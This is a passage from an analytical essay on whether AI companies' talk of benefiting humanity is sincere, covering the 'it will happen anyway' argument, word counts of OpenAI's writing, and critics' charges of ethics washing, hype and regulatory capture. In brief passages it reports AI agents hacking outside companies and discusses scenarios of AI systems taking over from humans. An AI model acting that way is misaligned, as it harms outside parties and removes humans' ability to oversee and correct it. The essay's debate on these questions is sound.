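| "advance science and benefit humanity" | DeepMind, earlier mission | Older talk in science and technology |
| "in the spirit of liberty" | OpenAI, 2015 | Silicon Valley libertarianism |
| "humanity as a whole" | OpenAI, 2015 | Too common to trace |
| "stop competing with and start assisting" | OpenAI, 2018 | Effective altruism and earlier writers on AI risk |
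| "humanity in the long run" | Anthropic, company values | Effective altruism |
| "race to the top" | Anthropic, company values | Ordinary business and policy language |

### "If it's going to happen anyway"

A company that promises to benefit humanity still owes people an explanation of why it is building something it considers dangerous. Altman gave one in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, about six months before they announced OpenAI. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get "startup-like compensation" if it worked. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

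Askell and Carlsmith give Anthropic's version. If powerful AI is "coming regardless", they write, it is better to have labs focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the field to developers who care less. They call this "a calculated bet". The full argument needs four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
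4. By joining in, we would remove more danger than we add.

Altman stated the first and implied the second. In the email, he gave no reason to think his group would be more careful than Google, and he did not mention that a new competitor might make Google hurry.

His email also contains some evidence that AI was not unstoppable, because he thought he could hire many of the top 50 or so people in the field. If so few people mattered that much, their choices about whether to do this work could have changed a great deal. Governments have held back other technologies, including human cloning, although cloning never promised such large profits. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Hao complains that people who fear AGI and people who want it sooner both treat it as inevitable.

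The argument that AI is coming anyway also leaves out when it will come. Even if AI is certain to arrive, it may be safer if it arrives after ten more years of safety research.

People who accept the argument have a better case for inevitability now than Altman had in 2015. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", where a company that stops building it cannot stop the others. But people who believed the argument helped create that world. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google, Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI, and each new lab gave the others a reason to go faster.

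Dario Amodei no longer treats the speed of AI development as fixed, either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he calls on developers to improve their models more slowly. If companies and governments can do that together, the arrival date of powerful AI depends on what people do. He can still say that no single company could bring about the slowdown by quitting.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence first. As Roytburg and Miller summarise his position, nobody will be able to control a superintelligence built with current methods, so a careful lab would fail along with a careless one. Amodei replies that the risk depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add, how well they can look inside a system, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks it is a mistake to see AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice"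 with fixed odds. His view is plausible for misuse, since a company can make its model harder to use for building a biological weapon. Whether it holds for loss of control depends on whether the technical problem can be solved in time, and the two men disagree about that.

Being first also helps only if the winner can use its lead. If a careless rival finishes an equally dangerous system six months later, the careful lab has given the world six months.

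A lab's claim to be more careful than the others is hard to trust, because nearly everyone who starts an AI lab believes it and outsiders have no say. OpenAI's Charter promised to help a rival, but OpenAI would have decided which rivals were "value-aligned" enough to deserve it. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still thinks he is the wrong person to set the pace, because Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell its shares. Defenders can answer that a lab may bind itself with outside checks, though how much this helps depends on how good the checks are. Altman did tell Musk that the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

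The danger that a new lab adds is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab leads and 10% if a careful one does, and that a new careful lab has a 30% chance of taking the lead. Its arrival cuts the overall risk from 20% to 17%:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

Now suppose the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds four percentage points to the risk, whoever leads. The total rises to 21%, and the careful founders have made the world more dangerous. In this example, they would break even if the hurry added three points, and no one can measure the risk nearly that precisely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled such races in 2013, in *Racing to the Precipice*, and found that adding more teams can make a disaster more likely.

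A careful lab may not stay careful. Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success is "central to our mission" because it lets Anthropic study frontier models and influence policy and industry norms. They may well be right, but by this reasoning Anthropic can count almost any profitable decision as serving its mission.

The labs reply that people who don't build AI can't make it safe. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", and in 2023 it added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wants to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety. This reply has some force, because researchers can't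 study the faults of a frontier model without access to one. But it explains why they need that access better than it explains why their employer has to train the next model.

The "anyway" argument also relies on an odd combination of two views about how much control developers have. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotypes in the debate over AI. People who worry about extinction supposedly see the future as partly out of developers' hands, because of geopolitics and competition. People who worry about present harms supposedly think developers have a great deal of control and should answer for what they build. A lab that uses the "anyway" argument takes the first view about whether AI gets built and the second about how it gets built. A single company can consistently hold both views, but they are harder to combine for the few leading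 companies, which could do much more about the pace together than any could alone.

Effective altruists will recognise the reasoning from their own advice about jobs at the labs. But Altman didn't need the movement to think of it, and he named his project after an older example, the Manhattan Project. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. Most of the physicists carried on, but Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos, and he is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience.

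### Counting OpenAI's words

A few famous documents may misrepresent how a company usually talks. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, therefore examined 454 documents (424 website articles and 30 research publications) that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted how often words appeared each year, grouping related forms such as "safe", "safely" and "safety". They also read the passages that used "ethics", "ethical" and similar words.

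Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) contained such a word. Eleven used it once, and none used it more than three times. The article that used it most announced that OpenAI had hired a compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included "Ethics". Only seven of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had labelled "Ethics & Safety" mentioned ethics in the text.

| Year | Safe, safety | Risk | Benefit humanity | Ethics |
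|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 4 | 2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 18 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 18 | 7 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 10 | 3 |

Despite its famous mission, OpenAI rarely wrote about benefiting humanity. The phrase appeared 57 times in almost ten years of its web articles, compared with nearly 1,700 mentions of safety.

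The jump after 2022 is in raw counts. OpenAI had many more products to write about after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so almost any word might have become more common. Comparing two words within the same year avoids this problem. OpenAI mentioned safety more than six times as often as risk in 2019, but less than twice as often by 2024, so risk did become more prominent relative to safety. Some of the 2019 mentions of safety, though, refer to a piece of software called Safety Gym.

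"Policy" is an even better example of how word counts can mislead. It appeared 143 times in OpenAI's articles in 2017, but most of those articles were about reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, rather than government. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

Research publications used the language of ethics more often. Of the 180 that the three researchers checked, 31 (17.2%) contained an "ethic-" word, and 30 of these went into the final collection. Of the three publications that used such words most, two were written by OpenAI with outside co-authors. The third was *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell. OpenAI's wording therefore varied with its audience.

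Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, pushed questions of justice aside, and engaged in significant ethics washing, using ethical language for reputation without letting it limit its conduct. The counts support the first part of this quite well. They can't establish ethics washing, because the researchers left comparing OpenAI's words with its actions to future work. The accusation is also slightly strange because OpenAI almost never mentions ethics, so it holds only if the company used the language of safety for the same purpose.

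OpenAI's preference for the word "safety" may only show which group it listened to. Bristow and colleagues point out that "safety" and "ethics" mark out camps in the debate even though they are poor labels, since longtermism is itself a view in ethics and a person whom a biased police system singles out has a safety problem. Effective altruists shaped the "safety" camp, so we would expect OpenAI to prefer that word if they had influenced it. But regulators, lawyers and engineers like the word too, and many of OpenAI's later uses are in routine phrases such as "safety testing". Counting phrases like "existential risk" and "future generations" would be a better test of the movement's influence, but they are not among the nine terms that the researchers tabulated for each year.

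A count of this kind can't establish a motive, because someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe and a company that wanted to reassure customers would both write about safety a great deal.

### What researchers claim for their own papers

Most of the labs' early technical staff came from machine-learning research, where people rarely claimed to be helping humanity. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008–09 and 2018–19. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to any need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Researchers usually justified their work by its performance, novelty or efficiency. Between the two periods, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55%.

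These figures describe research culture before ChatGPT and are weak evidence about motives. A scientist who hopes to cure a disease may still write a paper about a faster algorithm, because reviewers judge the algorithm's speed.

In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, then replaced the statements with a checklist a year later. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) studied 300 of them. Some authors were specific about who might gain or lose, others were vague, and some with theoretical papers wrote that they foresaw no consequences at all. People who have to write about the good of society will write something whether or not they have thought about it. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022), which collected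 the statements from the whole conference, concluded that such a requirement needs clearer guidance and better incentives.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which Dario Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic co-wrote, appeared at that conference. The paper discussed misuse, bias and energy use at length. The benefits it listed for language models included help with grammar, stories for games and better answers from search engines. Two years earlier, OpenAI had promised in its Charter to benefit all of humanity.

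More researchers now work directly on the dangers of AI. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 (about 6%) on AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and 609 combined the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were within one camp. OpenAI's habit of writing "safety" and avoiding "ethics" therefore matches a division among researchers. But the analysis doesn't cover how researchers justify their papers, so it can't show whether Birhane's 15% has risen.

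If the older figure is typical, the labs' founders probably learned to talk about benefiting humanity from Silicon Valley, or from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the effective altruists, rather than from the papers they read and wrote. These influences are hard to separate in any one person. Musk, for example, ran technology companies in California and recommended Bostrom's book to his followers a year before he sent Altman that first draft.

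## Why do critics say the talk is insincere?

Many people don't believe the labs' talk of benefiting humanity. Critics on the left tend to think the labs are trying to improve their reputations. Some officials in the Trump administration think the labs want to hinder their competitors or the president. Few of these critics offer evidence of what anyone at a lab privately believes. They mostly argue that the talk is too convenient to be sincere, or they object to its effects, an objection that can be right even if all the founders are sincere.

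### Words that bind nobody

The term "ethics washing" comes from greenwashing, in which a company advertises its concern for the environment while continuing to pollute. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, thinks that companies use ethics washing to calm critics and fend off regulation. He traces its spread to the scandals of the late 2010s. In 2018, for example, journalists revealed that the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, and that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Technology companies responded with principles and advisory boards. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, of which two came out in 2014 and 16 in 2018.

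The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Scandals make regulation likelier.
2. A company that looks responsible can calm its critics and make new laws seem unnecessary.
3. Ethical principles are usually vague and no outsider can enforce them, so they cost a company almost nothing.
4. A company will therefore adopt them whether or not it plans to change anything.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped popularise the term in 2019, had seen an example of the third premise. He sat on the European Union's expert group on AI and helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Industry representatives and some other members insisted on removing the phrase.

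The argument seems sound, but it shows only that ethical language is poor evidence of good intentions. Critics often go further and treat the same language as evidence of bad intentions. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar writing in the same special issue, looks for a middle ground between ethics washing and "ethics bashing", which means dismissing all moral argument about technology because companies abuse it.

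The frontier labs don't fit the theory perfectly. OpenAI's promise to help a rival was specific enough for outsiders to notice if OpenAI broke it. The theory also predicts that companies will use ethics to keep the government away, yet Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would welcome a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A cynic can answer that asking for federal rules is easy while the president opposes them, and that a company can favour regulation in general and fight every actual bill. Both points are fair, but they mean judging the company by how it treats particular bills instead of by its language.

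### Philanthropy that changes nothing

The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argued at the Oxford Union, a debating society, that modern philanthropy launders reputations, in some cases egregiously and in others more modestly. Her egregious cases are the great foundations that Carnegie and Rockefeller built with money from extractive industries. She gives effective altruism as her example of the modest form, which is harder to see because the donors may mean well.

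She starts from the claim that the economic system that makes a few people enormously rich also does great harm. Effective altruists treat giving as a kind of investment and look for the largest measurable return. In her view, a donor who thinks this way never has to ask where the money came from or whether the system should change, and so leaves the system as it was while feeling like one of the greatest altruists in history.

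Crary (2026) argues in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* that longtermists present artificial general intelligence as humanity's most important philanthropic project. In her account, this lets an AI company describe its ordinary business as philanthropy, and treat biased algorithms and the energy its data centres use as minor harms by comparison.

The claim about giving is partly right, because effective altruists do prefer benefits they can estimate. But their method doesn't rule out political change, and Open Philanthropy has spent heavily on criminal justice reform in the United States and on campaigns against caging hens. Crary would probably reply that this is still a search for returns, and that people who reason so abstractly will miss injustices they could recognize only from history and the victims' experience. This disagreement is about how to think morally,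 and it would remain even if every donor had good motives.

Some critics say effective altruism flatters the rich. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues more bluntly that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. But a philosophy that tells people to give their money away seems a bad choice for that purpose, and most technology billionaires never adopted it. If Peter Singer is right that failing to donate is like leaving a child to drown in a pond, a billionaire who keeps his fortune is letting children die. The charge is stronger against earning to give, which gave people a moral reason to get rich, and which Sam Bankman-Fried used as one.

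Crary's evidence that AI leaders think of their business as charity is weak. She quotes Elon Musk saying of his companies, "They are philanthropy", but he said this in 2022, the year before he founded his own AI lab, and he was talking about SpaceX, Tesla, Neuralink and the Boring Company. Many longtermists also regard building AGI as the greatest threat there is, and some want to stop it. Her description fits the labs' own argument much better, since a company that thinks the world is safer with a careful developer in front can present its growth as a public service.

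She also argues that longtermism came before effective altruism and grew out of Silicon Valley transhumanism. She notes that Toby Ord was working with Nick Bostrom by 2006 and that Yudkowsky was posting about "effective altruism" in 2007. She may have the order right, but it hardly supports the charge of insincerity, because people who argued about superintelligence on obscure mailing lists years before anyone could make money from it probably believed what they wrote.

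### Does talk of extinction sell AI?

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their largest models for six months. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, wrote a reply with her three co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models. They said the letter's imagined future distracted from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decisions, has made a similar complaint.

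Critics often also accuse labs of hype. They argue that a lab that warns about extinction is advertising, because a machine that could kill everyone must be extremely capable, and customers and investors pay for capability.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls both stories clearly false. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the rationalists, is hardly neutral, but he has good evidence. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, at 10% or higher. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but the fear is clearly common among people with no commercial interest in AI. Alexander also links to the record of a long debate about superintelligence between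 Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry.

So the labs did not invent the fear to sell software. They could still use a sincere fear in their marketing, and Alexander's evidence doesn't rule that out. But other companies' behaviour makes it doubtful that the fear sells much. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft are promoting a more positive message about AI because they face a public backlash. If warnings of extinction were good advertising, one would expect these two companies to use them too.

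Amodei's critics also disagree about whether he talks about extinction too much or too little. Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (published under the username So8res, 2026) that Amodei avoids the subject. Soares says that when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and that the closest he came to an answer was saying the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If this account is right, it counts against the charge that Amodei plays up the danger to make his product seem powerful.

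The distraction charge needs evidence about where attention goes. Deepak P. (2024) makes the charge most carefully, in *AI Safety*. He imagines a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with race or gender. The software has no bug and nobody has hacked it, so it could pass a test of safety in the narrow sense. The applicant can't complain effectively unless the system has to explain its decisions, and Deepak P. finds that the debate about AI safety hardly ever mentions such transparency. Companies can therefore sell unfair systems as "safe AI".

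He thinks this has already influenced European law. In the first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people. In a press release of December 2023, the European Parliament spoke of making AI itself safe. This change in wording is only slight evidence, particularly as the same sentence included a promise to respect fundamental rights. The Act adopted in 2024 also classes AI for hiring as high-risk and sets rules for its data, documentation and human oversight, so legislators were evidently still considering people like his job applicant.

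Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but not less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

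The simple version of the charge, that each worry displaces another, looks wrong, although the experiments didn't measure how legislators spend their time or how donors spend their money, and a few headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage.

Crary also assumes that the future danger is mostly imaginary. In April 2026 she wrote that it was unclear why anyone should expect language models to become "agentic", a demanding term by which she meant able to step back and ask what one ought to do. But by September, as Curi and Caputo note, AI agents had hacked outside companies in a series of incidents. It is now much harder to call the loss of control a fantasy, though Gebru's complaints about workers and data don't depend on whether that danger is real.

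### Whom would safety rules shut out?

Economists use the term regulatory capture for rules that end up serving the industry they are supposed to restrain. Applied to AI, the charge has four steps:

1. Safety rules impose costs that don't shrink much for a small company.
2. Large labs can afford these costs more easily than start-ups and developers of free models can.
3. The large labs are asking for safety rules.
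4. They are asking because the rules would protect them from competition.

If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. These figures are invented, but the first two steps are plausible for most kinds of regulation. The size of the effect depends on how legislators write the rules. California's 2025 law on frontier models, which Anthropic endorsed, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

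David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, said in July 2026 that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", as *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reported. He was objecting to attempts to treat Chinese open models as the product of stolen intellectual property. American start-ups had built on one of these models, and he thought treating them as stolen would wreck open development in the United States. His complaint may be justified, but it is about copying and has little bearing on warnings of catastrophe.

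Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of pushing rules that could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. He is a more credible critic than a competitor would be, because he is an investor in Anthropic and would presumably profit from an oligopoly that included it.

The fourth step is the weak one. Trump himself has given a reason to doubt it by asking why AI leaders would seek regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" if the government enforced it strongly. The same rules can't both bankrupt the leading labs and give them control of the market, so Trump and Sacks need different explanations of what the labs want.

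A lab could also benefit from a rule that it supports for honest reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both favoured laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers wanted the Sunday trade. The bootleggers profited whether or not the Baptists were sincere. An AI company may employ both people who support a rule on principle and people who support it because it is good for business.

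This is why people who want strict regulation also worry about capture. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is a fool to say no rules are needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing in September that there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law so that they could work together. He feared they would collude and stifle competition.

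On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google. Their complaint is that the companies made an illegal agreement between competitors, not that the developers were insincere. They argue that customers will get less for their subscriptions if AI improves more slowly. Huamani explains that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to labs asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

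The subscribers therefore don't allege that the labs used safety talk to keep rivals out of the market, and they don't need to prove bad motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap work would be dangerous, but the court held that even a reasonable worry about safety was no defence. The subscribers will find it harder to show that four public statements amount to an agreement.

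The subscribers' case also depends on the labs having meant what they said about slowing down. If the companies talked about it and then carried on as before, no customer lost anything. Even the plaintiffs' lead lawyer accepts that AI is dangerous, and says it "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Within two days of the publication of Amodei's essay, Trump was describing the industry's warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and his legacy (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He added fear of AI to his list of supposed hoaxes, which already included climate change and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*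 (Gold, 2026), the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

Officials' main policy objection, as Scribner describes it, was that the movement's view of AI safety would make the United States fall behind China. Forlini adds that the administration feared a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies had driven up. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called the ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" that served to "strong arm" the armed forces. Sacks spoke of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

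Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reports critics' claims that Moskovitz's network was running a coordinated campaign to shape AI policy. His foundation funds a large part of the AI safety field, but it also publishes many of its grants. Paying people to argue for a view one holds is ordinary politics, and the administration's allies in the technology industry do it too.

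In a memo that circulated in the White House that month, an outside political adviser to Trump accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens" and "shrimp over families", and future people and possible machine minds above living Americans. Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, say the adviser also brought up abortion and veganism without tying them to Amodei.

The memo's author distorts a real feature of effective altruism. Effective altruists value a foreigner's life the same as a citizen's, not more, but because money saves far more lives in poor countries, a donor who counts everyone equally will send nearly all of it abroad. People who think they owe more to their fellow citizens do disagree with the movement, but that disagreement isn't about sincerity. The claim that Amodei helped build the movement is much weaker, since signing its giving pledge early didn't make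 him a founder.

Amodei was a slightly awkward choice as the face of "doomerism" because he had told readers to avoid it in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He used the word to mean both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk.

The administration never settled whether its opponents were lying or sincere. A hoax requires people who know that the story is false, but Michael said that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology", which suggests that its supporters believe in it. Forlini argues that opponents of regulation attacked the movement to discredit public worry about AI before it led to legislation. If so, the attacks didn't obviously work, since 63% of Americans in a *Politico* poll she cites saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

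### Sincere, and dangerous for that reason

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, thinks that the problem with effective altruists in the industry is that they mean it. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the largest sum of wellbeing. His argument has five steps:

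1. For a total utilitarian, it doesn't matter whether a person, a shrimp or a machine enjoys the wellbeing.
2. AI systems may become sentient, and may then turn electricity into happiness far more efficiently than people do.
3. In that case, the best outcome by this theory is one in which AIs have nearly all the resources.
4. People with real influence over AI hold this theory or something close to it.
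5. They may therefore accept a serious risk of human extinction for the sake of a larger total.

Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction as a goal. He is worried about gambles. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping people safely in charge guarantees 10 units of wellbeing. Letting AIs take over has a 90% chance of producing 1,000 units and a 10% chance of destroying everything. The gamble has the higher expected value by far:

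0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900

A strict total utilitarian would take it, and most other people would be horrified.

Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have described a possible compromise in which AIs receive 99.99% of resources and people keep 0.01%. If AIs are a thousand times better at producing wellbeing, reserving that share for people lowers the total by only about 0.01%, so a utilitarian with even slight doubts about the theory should be glad to do it. Hendrycks replies that nobody can control the future so precisely, and that a utilitarian forced to choose would choose the AIs.

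Hendrycks's first three steps follow fairly well from the theory, but his evidence for the fourth is poor. He relies on the impressions of Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and another 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists marriages and a shared house that link Anthropic's leaders to the movement, but a past marriage is weak evidence of a person's moral theory, and MacAskill himself has argued for giving weight to several moral theories at once. The constitution that Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith wrote for Claude tells it not to undermine human oversight, an instruction that people who hoped AIs would take over would be unlikely to give.

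Hendrycks proposes that the government might one day block utilitarian "insider threats" from influence inside AI companies. It is hard to see how officials could do this without testing employees' philosophical beliefs. He also recommends an alternative to utilitarianism called Eigenism, in which people care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. Eigenism protects humanity from replacement, but it has uncomfortable results too, because people often feel closest to others of their own nation or race.

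Some effective altruists took the criticism seriously. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the movement's forum, called the article well informed and told members to be ready to answer it.

Hendrycks's argument conflicts with nearly all the charges of insincerity. Ethics washing means using moral language that has no effect on what a company does, whereas he fears that moral beliefs will affect it far too much. Someone who hopes that happy machines will fill the galaxies isn't worrying about market share or trying to frighten customers into buying software. Hendrycks also contradicts Trump's talk of a hoax, though he agrees with the memo's line about machine minds. His argument is compatible with Crary's modest version of the reputation-cleansing charge, because she allows that donors may be honest.

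If the cynics are right, labs will drop their concern for safety or for the welfare of AIs as soon as it becomes expensive, whereas if Hendrycks is right, some of their staff will hold on to it even against the wishes of voters. Both views could be true of different people at the same lab, and many people have mixed motives. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) combines two of the worries, that the movement is too close to AI companies and that it is too willing to hand the future to AI. These worries are compatible because a sincere believer can also have a conflict of interest.

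### What remains if everyone is sincere?

Most of the charges combine a claim about motives with a claim about effects. The table separates the two claims, on the assumption that every founder, donor and employee believes what they say.

| Charge | Claimed motive | Claimed effect | If everyone is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics washing | To avoid regulation | Unenforceable promises take the place of law | The effect is still possible |
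| Reputation cleansing | To look virtuous | Donors leave a harmful system alone | Stands, if Crary is right about the system |
| Hype | To sell AI | Buyers and investors overrate it | Mostly fails |
| Distraction | To change the subject | Present harms get less attention | Still possible, but experiments count against it |
| Regulatory capture | To shut out rivals | Rules protect the largest labs | Stands, depending on the rules |
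| Trump's hoax | To sabotage the president | America falls behind China | The hoax fails, and the worry about China remains |
| Hendrycks's charge | To maximise wellbeing | Staff gamble with human survival | Requires sincerity |

If developers mean what they say, the accusation of a hoax fails, because nobody can sincerely take part in one. The accusation of hype almost fails too. A sincere warning might still make investors overrate a product, but a company that believes in a danger is entitled to mention it and would be wrong to keep quiet.

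Of the critics' charges, regulatory capture depends least on whether developers are sincere. A legislator who thinks a proposed rule would entrench Anthropic can oppose it without any view of Amodei's character. The charge of ethics washing is weaker if a company is honest, but it still has some force, because a government that relies on the company's voluntary promises has no protection when new managers arrive or money runs short.

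Another objection is more serious if the developers are sincere. It is the title of a Current Affairs article, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. A company that exaggerates the danger to impress investors is merely dishonest, but one that believes its own warnings is knowingly exposing everyone to the risk. The labs answer that someone else would build the technology anyway. Soares says he is not sure whether it is right to build it in that situation, but he is confident that anyone who does has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the situation. He thinks Anthropic is failing in that duty.

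## How could an outsider tell a sincere commitment from reputation management?

Outsiders have to infer founders' motives from what the founders say, in public and in private, and from what they give up. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. Their answer is roughly that an act is good evidence of a motive if it requires a sacrifice that someone without that motive wouldn't make. This test works less well for AI companies than one might hope, partly because critics use "insincere" to mean several different things.

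### Five meanings of "insincere"

Suppose the head of an AI company says the company exists to benefit humanity, and a critic calls this insincere. The critic could mean at least five things.

| Meaning | Example | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about a motive | The founder wants only money and knows it | Private messages or testimony that contradict the public reason |
| Mixed motives presented as pure | The founder wants to help people and to get rich, but mentions only the first | Choices in which the two motives conflict |
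| Self-deception | The founder honestly believes a story that happens to suit the company | Whether the belief is older than the financial stake, and whether the founder looks for evidence against it |
| Mission drift | The founder meant it, and the company slowly moved away from it | Dated documents, budgets and staffing over several years |
| A statement that nobody believes or disbelieves | A communications team wrote it, and no one has asked whether it is true | Who drafted it, and whether anyone uses it to make decisions |

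Almost everyone has mixed motives. A surgeon can enjoy both curing people and earning a lot without being a fraud, and misleads patients only by implying that money plays no part. A company that profits from doing good would behave the same way for either reason, so an outsider needs a case in which the two motives conflict to learn which matters more. A private message in which a founder looks forward to being rich shows that money was one motive, but not that it was the only one.

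A company that sincerely believed its founding statement can later act against it in exactly the same way as one that was lying. Early private documents are better evidence for telling the two apart than later conduct, because they can show what people believed at the start.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warns against assuming that a signal means whatever its sender intended. People who assume this will treat every misleading statement as a hostile act, when the sender may have had no intention at all. Many slogans that have gone through repeated rounds of editing seem to have no intention behind them.

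### When talk is informative

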